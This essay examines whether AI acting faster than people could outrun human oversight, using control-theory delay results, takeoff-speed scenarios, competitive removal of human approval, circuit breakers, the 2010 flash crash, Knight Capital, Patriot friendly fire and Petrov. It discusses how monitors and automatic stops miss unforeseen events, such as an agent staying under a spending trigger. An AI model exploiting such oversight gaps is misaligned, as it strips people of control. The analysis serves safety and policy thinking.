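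They also point out that learning from experience is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed people at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades to learn from their own driving, because their developers couldn't put unsafe cars on the roads to speed up the learning.

Electricity is a weaker precedent for businesses that have no factory to rebuild. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to AI in under a year and a half. AI companies are among the most eager adopters, and a hospital would be right to move more slowly. But even if the whole economy takes decades to change, some parts of it could change very quickly.

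Narayanan and Kapoor also think that faster thinking adds little where the outcome is mostly unpredictable. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This year's ties between bots and professional forecasters fit that prediction, but the bots caught up too recently to tell whether they will pull ahead.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that AI cannot escape these limits by improving its own design, because many of them lie outside the AI systems, and adds that the limits should lie there. A safety test that regulators require is one such limit, and it lasts only as long as they keep requiring it.

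### Work that stays inside computers

The waits are shortest where a computer can both try an idea and check the result. DeBardeleben's example is the problem of finding the largest network in which each point has a limited number of connections and a message can get from any point to any other in a given number of steps. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 versions of this problem. Between January and early October 2026, they added 192 new records, affecting 80 of the entries. Older reports are incomplete, so the table cannot prove that AI caused the rush of new records, but DeBardeleben notes that it coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can do such work.

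Even in mathematics, people can become the slowest part of the process. OpenAI produced the October collection of papers by giving its unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. According to DeBardeleben, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians will need far longer to understand the proofs, but a computer can confirm many of them before then, and other programs can use the results immediately.

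Software development is almost entirely digital, which is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI research could speed itself up through software alone. Trading is too, since an order takes effect as soon as the exchange's computer accepts it.

Persuasion can also happen online, but its speed still depends on people. An AI system can write a message in a second, but the recipient reads about four words per second and may take weeks to change their mind. The system can make up for this by talking to millions of people at once, as Gustafson's law suggests, but it is less clear whether it would convince them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in existing tests are asked to give up little, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity.

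The fourth premise is therefore true of some work that computers can do from start to finish, but false of most work that depends on cells, factories or people's habits. Work that computers do alone can still harm people in the physical world, because computers already control payments, power stations and hospital records.

### When the wait comes too late

Slow physical steps give people time to respond only if they come before the harm. Suppose the 100-day project was a plan to build a dangerous device. If people do the thinking, the authorities have 100 days to discover it. If a machine does the thinking 100 times faster, they have less than 11 days. But for ten of those days the device still lacks its parts, which the supplier can refuse to send.

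The delay helps nobody if the harm is done before the evidence appears. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people breathe it in, so builders went on using it long after it had begun to kill. A faster computer could not have made the tumours appear sooner, though it might have found the pattern in medical records earlier. AI can also do harm before anyone discovers the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and hospitals could discover the mistake only by using the program on patients.

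The order of events also matters when one side attacks and the other defends. Sandberg gives the example of inventing an offensive technology before any defence against it exists. If the attack is a program and the defence requires new equipment, the attacker can act within minutes while the defender waits for a factory to make the equipment. A computer worm could disable a hospital's machines overnight, and replacing them might take weeks.

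## Why human reaction time could become the bottleneck

The fifth premise of the speed argument is that people and institutions cannot react at machine speed. For most serious problems, pressing a button is the quickest part of the reaction. Engineers on call for a computer system may need an hour to notice a fault, find its cause and correct it, and a legislature may need a year to pass a law. Whether such a delay is too long depends on how much the problem grows in the meantime. Control engineers, who design devices that keep something steady, such as thermostats and autopilots, can calculate exactly how much delay is too much for simple cases.

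### Delay in a control loop

Suppose that a disturbance of size y grows at rate a, so that the larger it is, the faster it grows. A controller pushes back in proportion to the size it saw T seconds earlier. Then

dy/dt = a × y(t) − k × y(t − T)

where k is the strength of the correction. If there were no delay, any k greater than a would make the disturbance shrink. With a delay, the controller works from an old measurement, so its correction is too weak while the disturbance is growing and too strong once it is shrinking. Sandberg compares this to steering a boat, where someone who reacts too slowly oversteers and sends the boat swaying from side to side.

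*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that this controller fails whenever aT is 1 or more, whatever the value of k. A larger k makes the controller less tolerant of delay, because a stronger correction overshoots further. The longest tolerable delay is almost 1/a when k is just above a, 0.60/a when k is twice a, and 0.15/a when k is ten times a.

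A disturbance that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a seconds, where 0.69 is ln 2. A controller with a reaction delay of T seconds can hold it steady only if aT is below 1, which means the disturbance must take longer than 0.69T to double. Close to that limit, a small error is enough to upset the balance. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) requires aT to stay below 0.33 for a controller to balance a pole reliably, which means a doubling time of at least 2.1T.

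| Controller | Delay | Control fails if the disturbance doubles within | Doubling time that leaves a safe margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 second | 0.69 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| On-call team | 1 hour | 42 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Legislature | 1 year | 8.3 months | 2.1 years |

The delays are round numbers, but they show how much depends on who has to react. Li and colleagues' illustration of an intelligence explosion began with software efficiency doubling every four and a half months. An on-call team could easily handle a problem that grew at that pace, but a legislature could not if it only adjusted its rules each year in proportion to what it had seen the year before. In practice, legislatures usually write rules for cases that have not happened yet, which requires some prediction.

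### What prediction can do

A predictive controller calculates how large the disturbance will be when its correction arrives, allowing for corrections already on their way, and responds to that estimate rather than to the disturbance it measured. Kunisch and Rodrigues tried this in a simulation of a disturbance spreading across a square, with eight sensors and eight devices to counteract it. At a delay that made a controller without prediction unstable, the predictive one brought the disturbance close to zero. The remaining error was proportional to the noise in the measurements.

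This method can work even when aT is above 1, but the controller has to know how the disturbance grows and how long its delay is. A legislature rarely knows either. Small mistakes also grow during the delay. Suppose a computer worm has infected 1,000 machines and the number doubles every ten minutes, while the on-call team needs an hour to respond. By then the worm will have infected 64,000 machines. If the team counted only 990 at the start, it will prepare to clean 63,360 and miss 640, and the worm will be back to 1,000 machines within seven minutes. If the team counted correctly but thought the number doubled every 11 minutes, the team will miss about 20,000.

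Better methods cannot remove this problem. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that in the worst case any controller of an unstable system multiplies its measurement errors by at least e^(aT), which is 64 for the worm. The paper's example is a person balancing a stick on one palm, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds between seeing the stick move and moving the hand. The formula gives a factor of at least 2.6 for a stick one and a half metres long. A stick a quarter of that length is harder to balance because it falls faster, which raises the factor to at least 6.7.

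These results apply to holding a growing process steady, but people can often end the process instead. If a kitchen fire doubles in size every minute and the fire brigade arrives after ten minutes, the fire will be about a thousand times larger, and aT will be nearly 7. The brigade can still put it out with enough water. The fire's growth may also have slowed by then because it has burned most of what was in the kitchen. A long delay is disastrous only if the damage done before help arrives is more than people can bear, or if the problem has grown too large for them to stop.

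### Falling behind

Sandberg describes two gaps that open when computers speed up and people do not. The cybernetic gap is the difference between the speed of computation and the speed of control. If a shop's pricing program changes a price every second and the manager checks once a day, the program makes 86,400 changes between checks. The ethical gap is the difference between the speed of computation and the speed at which people decide what it should be used for. The shop's directors may discuss only once a year whether the program should maximise profit or keep regular customers happy. Until then, the program could work correctly towards the wrong goal, and the manager would find no fault when checking it.

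The manager could narrow the cybernetic gap by buying faster monitoring software, but that would not help the directors, who need time to debate the shop's purpose. Sandberg expects more and more situations in which someone must act before anyone has worked out a policy.

People can also lose control of a system when they understand every part of it. *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) argues that the danger lies in speed rather than in an intelligence beyond human understanding. Programmers know what each trading algorithm does because they wrote it, but nobody can check how thousands of them will interact at full speed. This argument fits the software of 2018 better than today's language models, which learn most of their behaviour in training. Developers only partly understand these models, and speed makes that problem worse.

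Hutter imagined an extreme case of the cybernetic gap, in which a society of AI systems lives inside ever faster computers while people outside watch at their usual speed. At first the outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion. If events run ten times faster than they can follow, after one day they have studied the first 2.4 hours and are 21.6 hours behind. If events run a thousand times faster, a year of study covers less than nine hours of events. In the control loop, T grows every day, so a disturbance that the outsiders could have controlled at first eventually becomes too fast for them.

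Hutter expected the recording equipment to eventually fail too, leaving only coarse measurements such as statistical averages. Even a perfect recording might not help much, because data compressed as far as possible looks like random noise. The insiders could slow down and explain themselves at a pace outsiders can absorb, but then the insiders would be choosing what the outsiders hear.

However, a supervisor does not always need to follow everything. An auditor can find fraud in a company without watching every sale, and an electricity meter can show that a data centre is using twice the power its licence allows. Coarse measurements like these are enough for deciding to switch something off, though they give little information about what the computers were doing. A process is also not dangerous merely because nobody can follow it. Hutter thought his fast society would threaten outsiders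 if it expanded and competed with them for resources, but would be merely interesting to watch if it stayed within a fixed amount of matter.

### How much time a takeoff would leave

Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, gives the length of each. Sandberg explains the division in terms of what people would have time to do.

| Takeoff | Length | What people have time to do |
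|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Work out new responses and carry them out |
| Moderate | Months or years | Carry out plans made in advance and take some quick decisions |
| Fast | As little as minutes | Nothing that changes the outcome |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. They would call a six-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. A "slow takeoff" could therefore mean one that takes three years or one that takes three hundred years.

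The same takeoff also allows some groups many more responses than others. In six months, an on-call team could respond more than 4,000 times in a row, but a legislature might not pass its first law.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates what a takeoff lasting years might be like for decision-makers by imagining that the events of the century after 1925 took only a decade. People land on the Moon in 1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within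 24 hours.

If people had sped up too, history would have taken the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide how to respond. Institutions with fixed schedules would also have less time to respond. If a century of technology arrived in a decade, forty years' worth would arrive between American presidential elections.

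How long governments have to respond to a crisis depends on what speeds up. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and Soviet ships needed days to reach it. Faster research would not necessarily have shortened the crisis, because the voyage would have taken just as long unless something quicker had replaced the ships. The thought experiment is more convincing as an argument that governments would face more decisions than that they would have less time for each. A government might still have days to deal with each crisis but face ten times as many in the same year.

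MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people making hurried decisions would make more mistakes, including some that nobody could reverse. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate, since cures and other benefits would also arrive sooner.

### Leaving the loop by choice

People may stop trying to keep up with AI systems if waiting for human decisions puts them too far behind their competitors. Suppose two wholesalers use AI systems to order stock, each with a human in the loop, meaning that a manager must approve every order before the system places it. The system takes one minute to choose an order and the manager takes ten minutes to approve it, for a total of 11 minutes. A wholesaler that drops the approval can therefore place orders 11 times as fast. If both then buy a system that chooses in six seconds, an order with approval takes 10.1 minutes,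 and the wholesaler without approval is 101 times as fast. The manager works as quickly as before, but waiting for her now puts her company much further behind its competitor.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition will push people out of the loop in this way throughout the economy, without any AI system having to seize power. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments, supplies and the use of resources. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would then lose business to companies that hand over control, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Governments and cultural institutions would face the same pressure, and those that gave in would eventually replace those that resisted.

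Two further effects could make the change hard to reverse. Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, so the owners of fast systems have a reason to let those systems deal mainly with one another. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and workers will stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. After a few years, the wholesaler might want its manager to approve orders again and find that nobody on the staff still knows how to judge one.

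Being faster is not always an advantage, though. If the supplier's lorry leaves once a day, both wholesalers receive their goods at the same time, even if one spends ten minutes checking its order. Even when the delay costs money, the manager may make up for years of waiting by stopping one ruinous order. Competition favours dropping the check only where minutes or seconds decide who gets the business and mistakes are either cheap or paid for by somebody else. Financial trading often meets these conditions, but hospital care mostly does not.

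*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because chip factories and power grids need functioning governments and customers who can pay, and a society that handled the change badly might lose both. The doubt matters more for the final stage of this scenario than for its beginning. Today's AI systems can already choose an order faster than a manager can read it, so a company has a reason to stop having managers check orders even if AI never improves again.

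### Prepared plans and automatic stops

Planning ahead can shorten reaction time. Suppose the on-call team needs an hour to react: ten minutes to notice the fault, thirty to find the cause, fifteen to agree on a response and five to carry it out. If the team agrees on its responses beforehand, the delay falls to 45 minutes, and the shortest doubling time the team can control falls from 42 minutes to 31. Sandberg calls such responses "cached" actions, and in a moderate takeoff people may have time for little else.

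Governments can prepare too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they start designing institutions for new problems now, and explain the issues early to decision-makers, who would need less time to catch up later. Some measures may be possible only beforehand. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but a country that had already won would have little reason to agree.

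A plan saves the time needed to choose a response, but somebody still has to notice the problem and recognise which plan fits. An automatic stop can handle this step without a person. Japan's earthquake warning system detects the first tremors and halts trains before the damaging waves reach them, which no human operator could do reliably. Engineers use the term "circuit breaker", after the switch that cuts off an overloaded electric circuit, for a rule that stops a fast process so that people can catch up. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading.

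The earthquake system works because its designers knew what an earthquake looks like. Sandberg warns that a circuit breaker stops only the events that somebody described in advance, and that people who rely on it may feel safer than they are. A breaker causes false alarms if its trigger can occur without trouble, and it does nothing about trouble that occurs without the trigger. For example, a company might halt its AI agent whenever the agent spends more than £10,000 in an hour. The rule would not stop an agent that spent £9,000 every hour all night, or one that deleted the customer records without spending anything.

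A rule that stopped the agent whenever it did anything unusual would catch more unforeseen problems, but it would also interrupt so much harmless work that the company would be tempted to disable the rule, especially if its competitors had none. Stopping also has to be safe. An aircraft cannot shut off its engines and wait in the air, as a train can wait on the track, until someone works out what is wrong.

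### Faster tools and slower rules

People can also use fast machines to speed up their own responses. In Åström's calculations for balancing a pole, a controller with a delay of 0.07 seconds can reliably balance a pole no shorter than about half a metre. A camera that takes 50 pictures per second reduces the delay to 0.02 seconds, and the controller can then balance a pole only four centimetres long. Governments benefit from speed too. Sandberg notes that a state that can find a person in real time has far more power than one whose officials need weeks to search, and that computers could take over many of a state's routine decisions.

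An AI adviser could shorten the slower parts of a reaction by reading the evidence and proposing responses within seconds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such advisers might help significantly, but that good decisions would still be held up by the speed of human thought and institutional schedules. An official who gets a one-page summary of ten thousand events can either check it, which takes up much of the time it saved, or approve it unread and give up any real oversight.

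Hutter saw the same difficulty in connecting brains directly to computers. The electronic part could keep getting faster while the brain could not, so the brain would contribute less and less until it was unnecessary. Sandberg, who worries about institutions as well as individuals, expects governments to speed up the routine decisions that a computer can make by formula and neglect the slow, messy ones that need judgement. Governments could then make decisions that few people understand or regard as legitimate.

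However, people can govern a process without matching its speed. Sandberg observes that societies work in layers, with constitutions that change slowly, laws that change faster and policies that change faster still. Voters who have never heard of a decision can still control the rules under which an official made it. Empires solved a similar problem when messages took weeks to arrive. A distant province could rebel and fortify itself before the capital's army got there, so emperors gave local governors the power to respond at once.

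This arrangement fails if the layers no longer know what the others are doing. A governor with enough power to put down a rebellion also has enough to start one, and the capital has less time to find out when the governor can act quickly. Sandberg suggests that a similar gap may have contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, because banks changed their products faster than regulators came to understand them. The rules in force no longer covered what the banks were doing.

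Prepared plans, automatic stops and better tools all shorten T. Governments could also reduce a by slowing the process itself. Scaruffi expects something like speed limits for algorithms, with only the programs that police the others allowed to run faster. Making sure that the police programs worked would be hard because, as Scaruffi says of algorithms in general, nobody can check them at full speed. A plain delay is simpler. Sandberg mentions proposals to slow stock markets so that traders gain less from being a millisecond ahead.

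A speed limit also answers the argument about competition if it binds everyone. A haulage company whose drivers never slept would deliver sooner than its rivals, so many countries limit driving hours for all of them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage to protect themselves this way, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion. Enforcement would also be difficult. An inspector outside a data centre cannot tell how fast the models inside are making decisions, so a speed limit for AI would need something like the device that records driving time in European lorries.

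## Markets and weapons that act faster than people

For decades, stock exchanges and armed forces have used machines that act faster than their operators. Most of these machines followed narrow rules and none improved itself, so their failures show how much trouble speed can cause even without intelligence.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) took almost five months to explain why. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their findings to 30 September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official timeline and analyses the trading records.

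The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., in a volatile market with fewer and fewer buyers, a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The fund used a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

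High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If the fast firms then traded the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, the program would aim to sell 3,600, even with no new buyers. Other traders bought cheap E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

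By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices steadied. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported that the E-mini then rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4 percent, in three minutes.

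The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of those kept falling. Many small investors had placed orders to sell if a price dropped to a certain level, and there were now hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

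People still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but worsened it by taking the last contracts available at each price just before the price moved. The market data company Nanex doubted that the mutual fund was to blame. It found that the fund's program waited for buyers to come to it and did most of its selling after the low, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012). The official figures fit the claim about timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which they said had added to the pressure on prices that day.

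None of this required an intelligent machine. Somebody at the fund had time to switch the program off during the 13 minutes, but it was hard to know that they should. The five-second pause helped even though nobody could have found the cause in that time, apparently because it let buyers' orders accumulate. One recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it, but prices began to recover so soon afterwards that coincidence seems unlikely.

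### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while its staff looked for a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program ran on eight servers. In late July a technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

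The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders carrying the signal and kept sending orders to the exchanges for each one, even after it was filled.

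In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 per second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff could have found the fault earlier. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the old function, but they did not normally read messages of that kind. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. One attempted repair made matters worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those too.

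The program was no more intelligent than a mail-sorting machine, and a technician made the original mistake. But a clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have placed only 270 orders in 45 minutes. The SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight regained control only when it stopped the program. Linking the program to Knight's $2 million limit could have stopped it automatically much sooner, since at the average rate of trading the position would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight had chosen the limit before the market opened, so an automatic stop would have needed no further human decision. The SEC later imposed a $12 million penalty.

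### Crashes that last less than a second

People could at least watch these two failures as they happened. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched for crashes that nobody could have watched. They published a later version as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). Their data were US share prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted an event as a crash if the price

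- fell at least ten times in a row without rising,
- fell by more than 0.8 percent in total, and
- did so in less than 1.5 seconds.

The study defined a spike as the reverse of a crash. It found 18,520 crashes and spikes, on average a dozen or more per trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds, about a ninth of the time a person needs to click a mouse when a light comes on.

The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, as ordinary price movements do, meaning that each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They interpreted this to mean that people can no longer influence prices over such short times, so the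 market enters an "all-machine phase".

They explained the frequent crashes in this phase with a simple model. Each trader looks at the last *m* price movements and follows one of about 2^(m+1) strategies. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and a hundred traders will seldom choose the same one. If *m* is 3, there are only 16, so about six traders share each strategy and buy or sell at the same moment. Fast programs have no time to consult a long price history, so *m* is small and the crowds are large. The typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders in a crowded market, but only with the square root of that number in an uncrowded one, because independent orders mostly cancel out.

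Golub and colleagues blamed market rules instead. They studied 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and attributed 68 percent to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order lets a trader buy or sell everything on offer at one exchange, at worse and worse prices, provided the trader also sends orders for the best prices displayed at the others. Because the rules protect only the best price at each exchange, a large sweep can push the price down at one exchange while better prices go unused elsewhere. In October 2008 the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in under 400 milliseconds this way, then immediately recovered.

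Spikes were about as common as crashes, so Johnson and colleagues argued that a faulty rule about crashes could not be the cause. This doesn't rule out Golub's explanation, because traders can use sweep orders both to buy and to sell.

If one large order is enough to cause a crash, a person could have placed it. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 percent, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 percent. Shares with few waiting orders were the most vulnerable. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008, compared with nine for Apple. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest second, so it was hard to distinguish one large order from a rapid series of small ones.

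In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) repeated the analysis with much finer timing. In 100 heavily traded stocks, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, when traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. The largest price jumps tended to involve little trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of orders, which both people and programs can create by cancelling orders.

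These studies weaken Johnson's explanation but not his observation, because nobody can intervene within a second and a half, regardless of who placed the first order. The harm was usually small. About a quarter of the price changes that Braun and colleagues studied had almost reversed after a single trade, although some 30 percent stayed mostly in place over the next hundred. Other traders' orders brought the prices back, without any person deciding to restore them. In Johnson's model, crashes happen because the programs are simple. More sophisticated programs might use more varied strategies and crowd together less, unless many firms bought the same one.

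### How trading halts work now

The SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks a month after the 2010 crash. The first version stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands have since replaced it, and exchanges do not allow trades outside them. The bands follow each stock's average price over the preceding five minutes, and their width depends on the type of stock and the time of day, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes the separate limits for futures.

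| What happens to the price | What the exchanges do |
|---|---|
| One stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Stop trading in that stock for five minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Stop trading in all US stocks for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | Close the stock market for the day |
| US stock index futures move 3.5% within an hour overnight | Stop trading in those futures for two minutes |

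Trading halted across the market on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Each halt lasted 15 minutes, long enough for people to read the news and talk to one another. The pause in 2010 lasted only five seconds and helped mainly by letting orders collect.

All these rules respond to price moves, so they miss problems that don't move prices far enough. Most of Johnson's crashes would stay well inside a 5 percent band. Knight's trades helped move 75 stocks by more than 5 percent, but only 37 of those by more than 10 percent. Even if all 75 had stopped trading, Knight's program could have kept trading the others. The SEC's complaint was about a different safeguard. Since 2011, SEC rules have required brokers to check orders before they reach the market, and Knight had no such check where it needed one.

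A halt in one market can also cause confusion in another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that own baskets of shares. Traders could not tell what a fund was worth when some of its holdings were halted, so they were reluctant to buy, and prices fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues still favour short pauses, followed by an auction that brings buyers and sellers back at the same time.

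### Weapons that must fire within seconds

Some weapons have to act faster than a person can decide. Suppose a missile flies five metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 900 metres per second it will arrive in half a minute, and a gun with a range of a kilometre and a half can shoot at it for less than two seconds.

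| Threat | Time available |
|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away | About half a second |
| Fast anti-ship missile coming over the horizon | About 30 seconds |
| Slower anti-ship missile coming over the horizon | About 90 seconds |
| Nuclear missile from a submarine near the coast | Under 15 minutes |
| Nuclear missile from another continent | About 30 minutes |

Since about 1980, navies have used guns that automatically find, track and shoot at incoming missiles, and some tanks carry similar devices against grenades. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch the weapon on. This works fairly well at sea, because few friendly objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile does. It is harder to use such a weapon to guard airspace that both sides fly in.

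### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, so about two in eleven of the targets they destroyed were friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a Patriot tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked its radar.

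According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot system's computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons on a screen. They also send coded signals that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching object was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile. A crew that sees only a missile icon and gets no reply to its coded signal has little evidence for overruling the computer, even though a minute is more than enough time to press a button.

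The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the shootings. According to SpaceNews, it found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that the soldiers should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine Patriot data with data from other battlefield sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise".

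Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, made a simpler criticism in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the skies over Iraq and almost any aircraft there was its own. His objection suggests a remedy that does not require people to react faster. Commanders could have required human approval for every shot at an aircraft and kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles, which rise and fall along a very different path.

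The Patriot was more sophisticated than Knight's program, but it did not understand the war. Misidentification caused the deaths, and the pressure to fire quickly left little chance to correct the error. The army responded by changing equipment, software and tactics. A slower Patriot would have been easier to check, but it might have let some of the nine missiles through.

### Minutes to judge a nuclear warning

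A nuclear warning leaves more time than the Patriot crew had, but the decision is much harder. After officers confirm a launch and reach their country's leader, perhaps ten minutes remain before the missiles land, or fewer if they came from a nearby submarine.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

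Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. His case still shows what a person can add to a fast warning system. The computer applied its rule to the light the satellites detected, while Petrov asked whether such an attack made sense and could compare the warning with a second source. He had time for both because missiles take half an hour to cross the world. No harm resulted, so the case is better evidence about recovery than about damage. It also does not show that doubt is always right, since a doubting officer could delay the response to a real attack.

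The deadline for deciding whether to retaliate depends on policy as well as on the speed of missiles. A government that plans to launch its missiles before the enemy can destroy them has to decide within minutes, but one with submarines that an attacker cannot find can wait to see whether any warheads detonate.

### "Battlefield singularity" and "hyperwar"

Some Chinese military writers expect the same pressure to spread to combat in general. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania reported their idea that AI will speed up fighting until human thought cannot keep pace, so that commanders have to leave many decisions to machines. This singularity is much smaller than Vinge's because it requires only machines that decide well enough and much faster than people, not machines that improve themselves or think better.

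In the same year, the retired American general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain used the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which people make almost none of the decisions between detecting a target and attacking it. They wanted the United States to prepare for it. *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* (2019) warns that the rapid spread of military AI could make rivalry between great powers less stable.

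Both ideas are forecasts, and articles by individual officers do not show what China's armed forces will do. A more basic objection is that armies also have to move, and a column of tanks travels no faster than its fuel lorries, even if a computer can choose a target in a millisecond. In Ukraine, drone crews can hit a vehicle within minutes of finding it, yet the front line has often moved only a few kilometres in months. Decisions have sped up much more in some parts of war, such as air defence and drone attacks, than in others.

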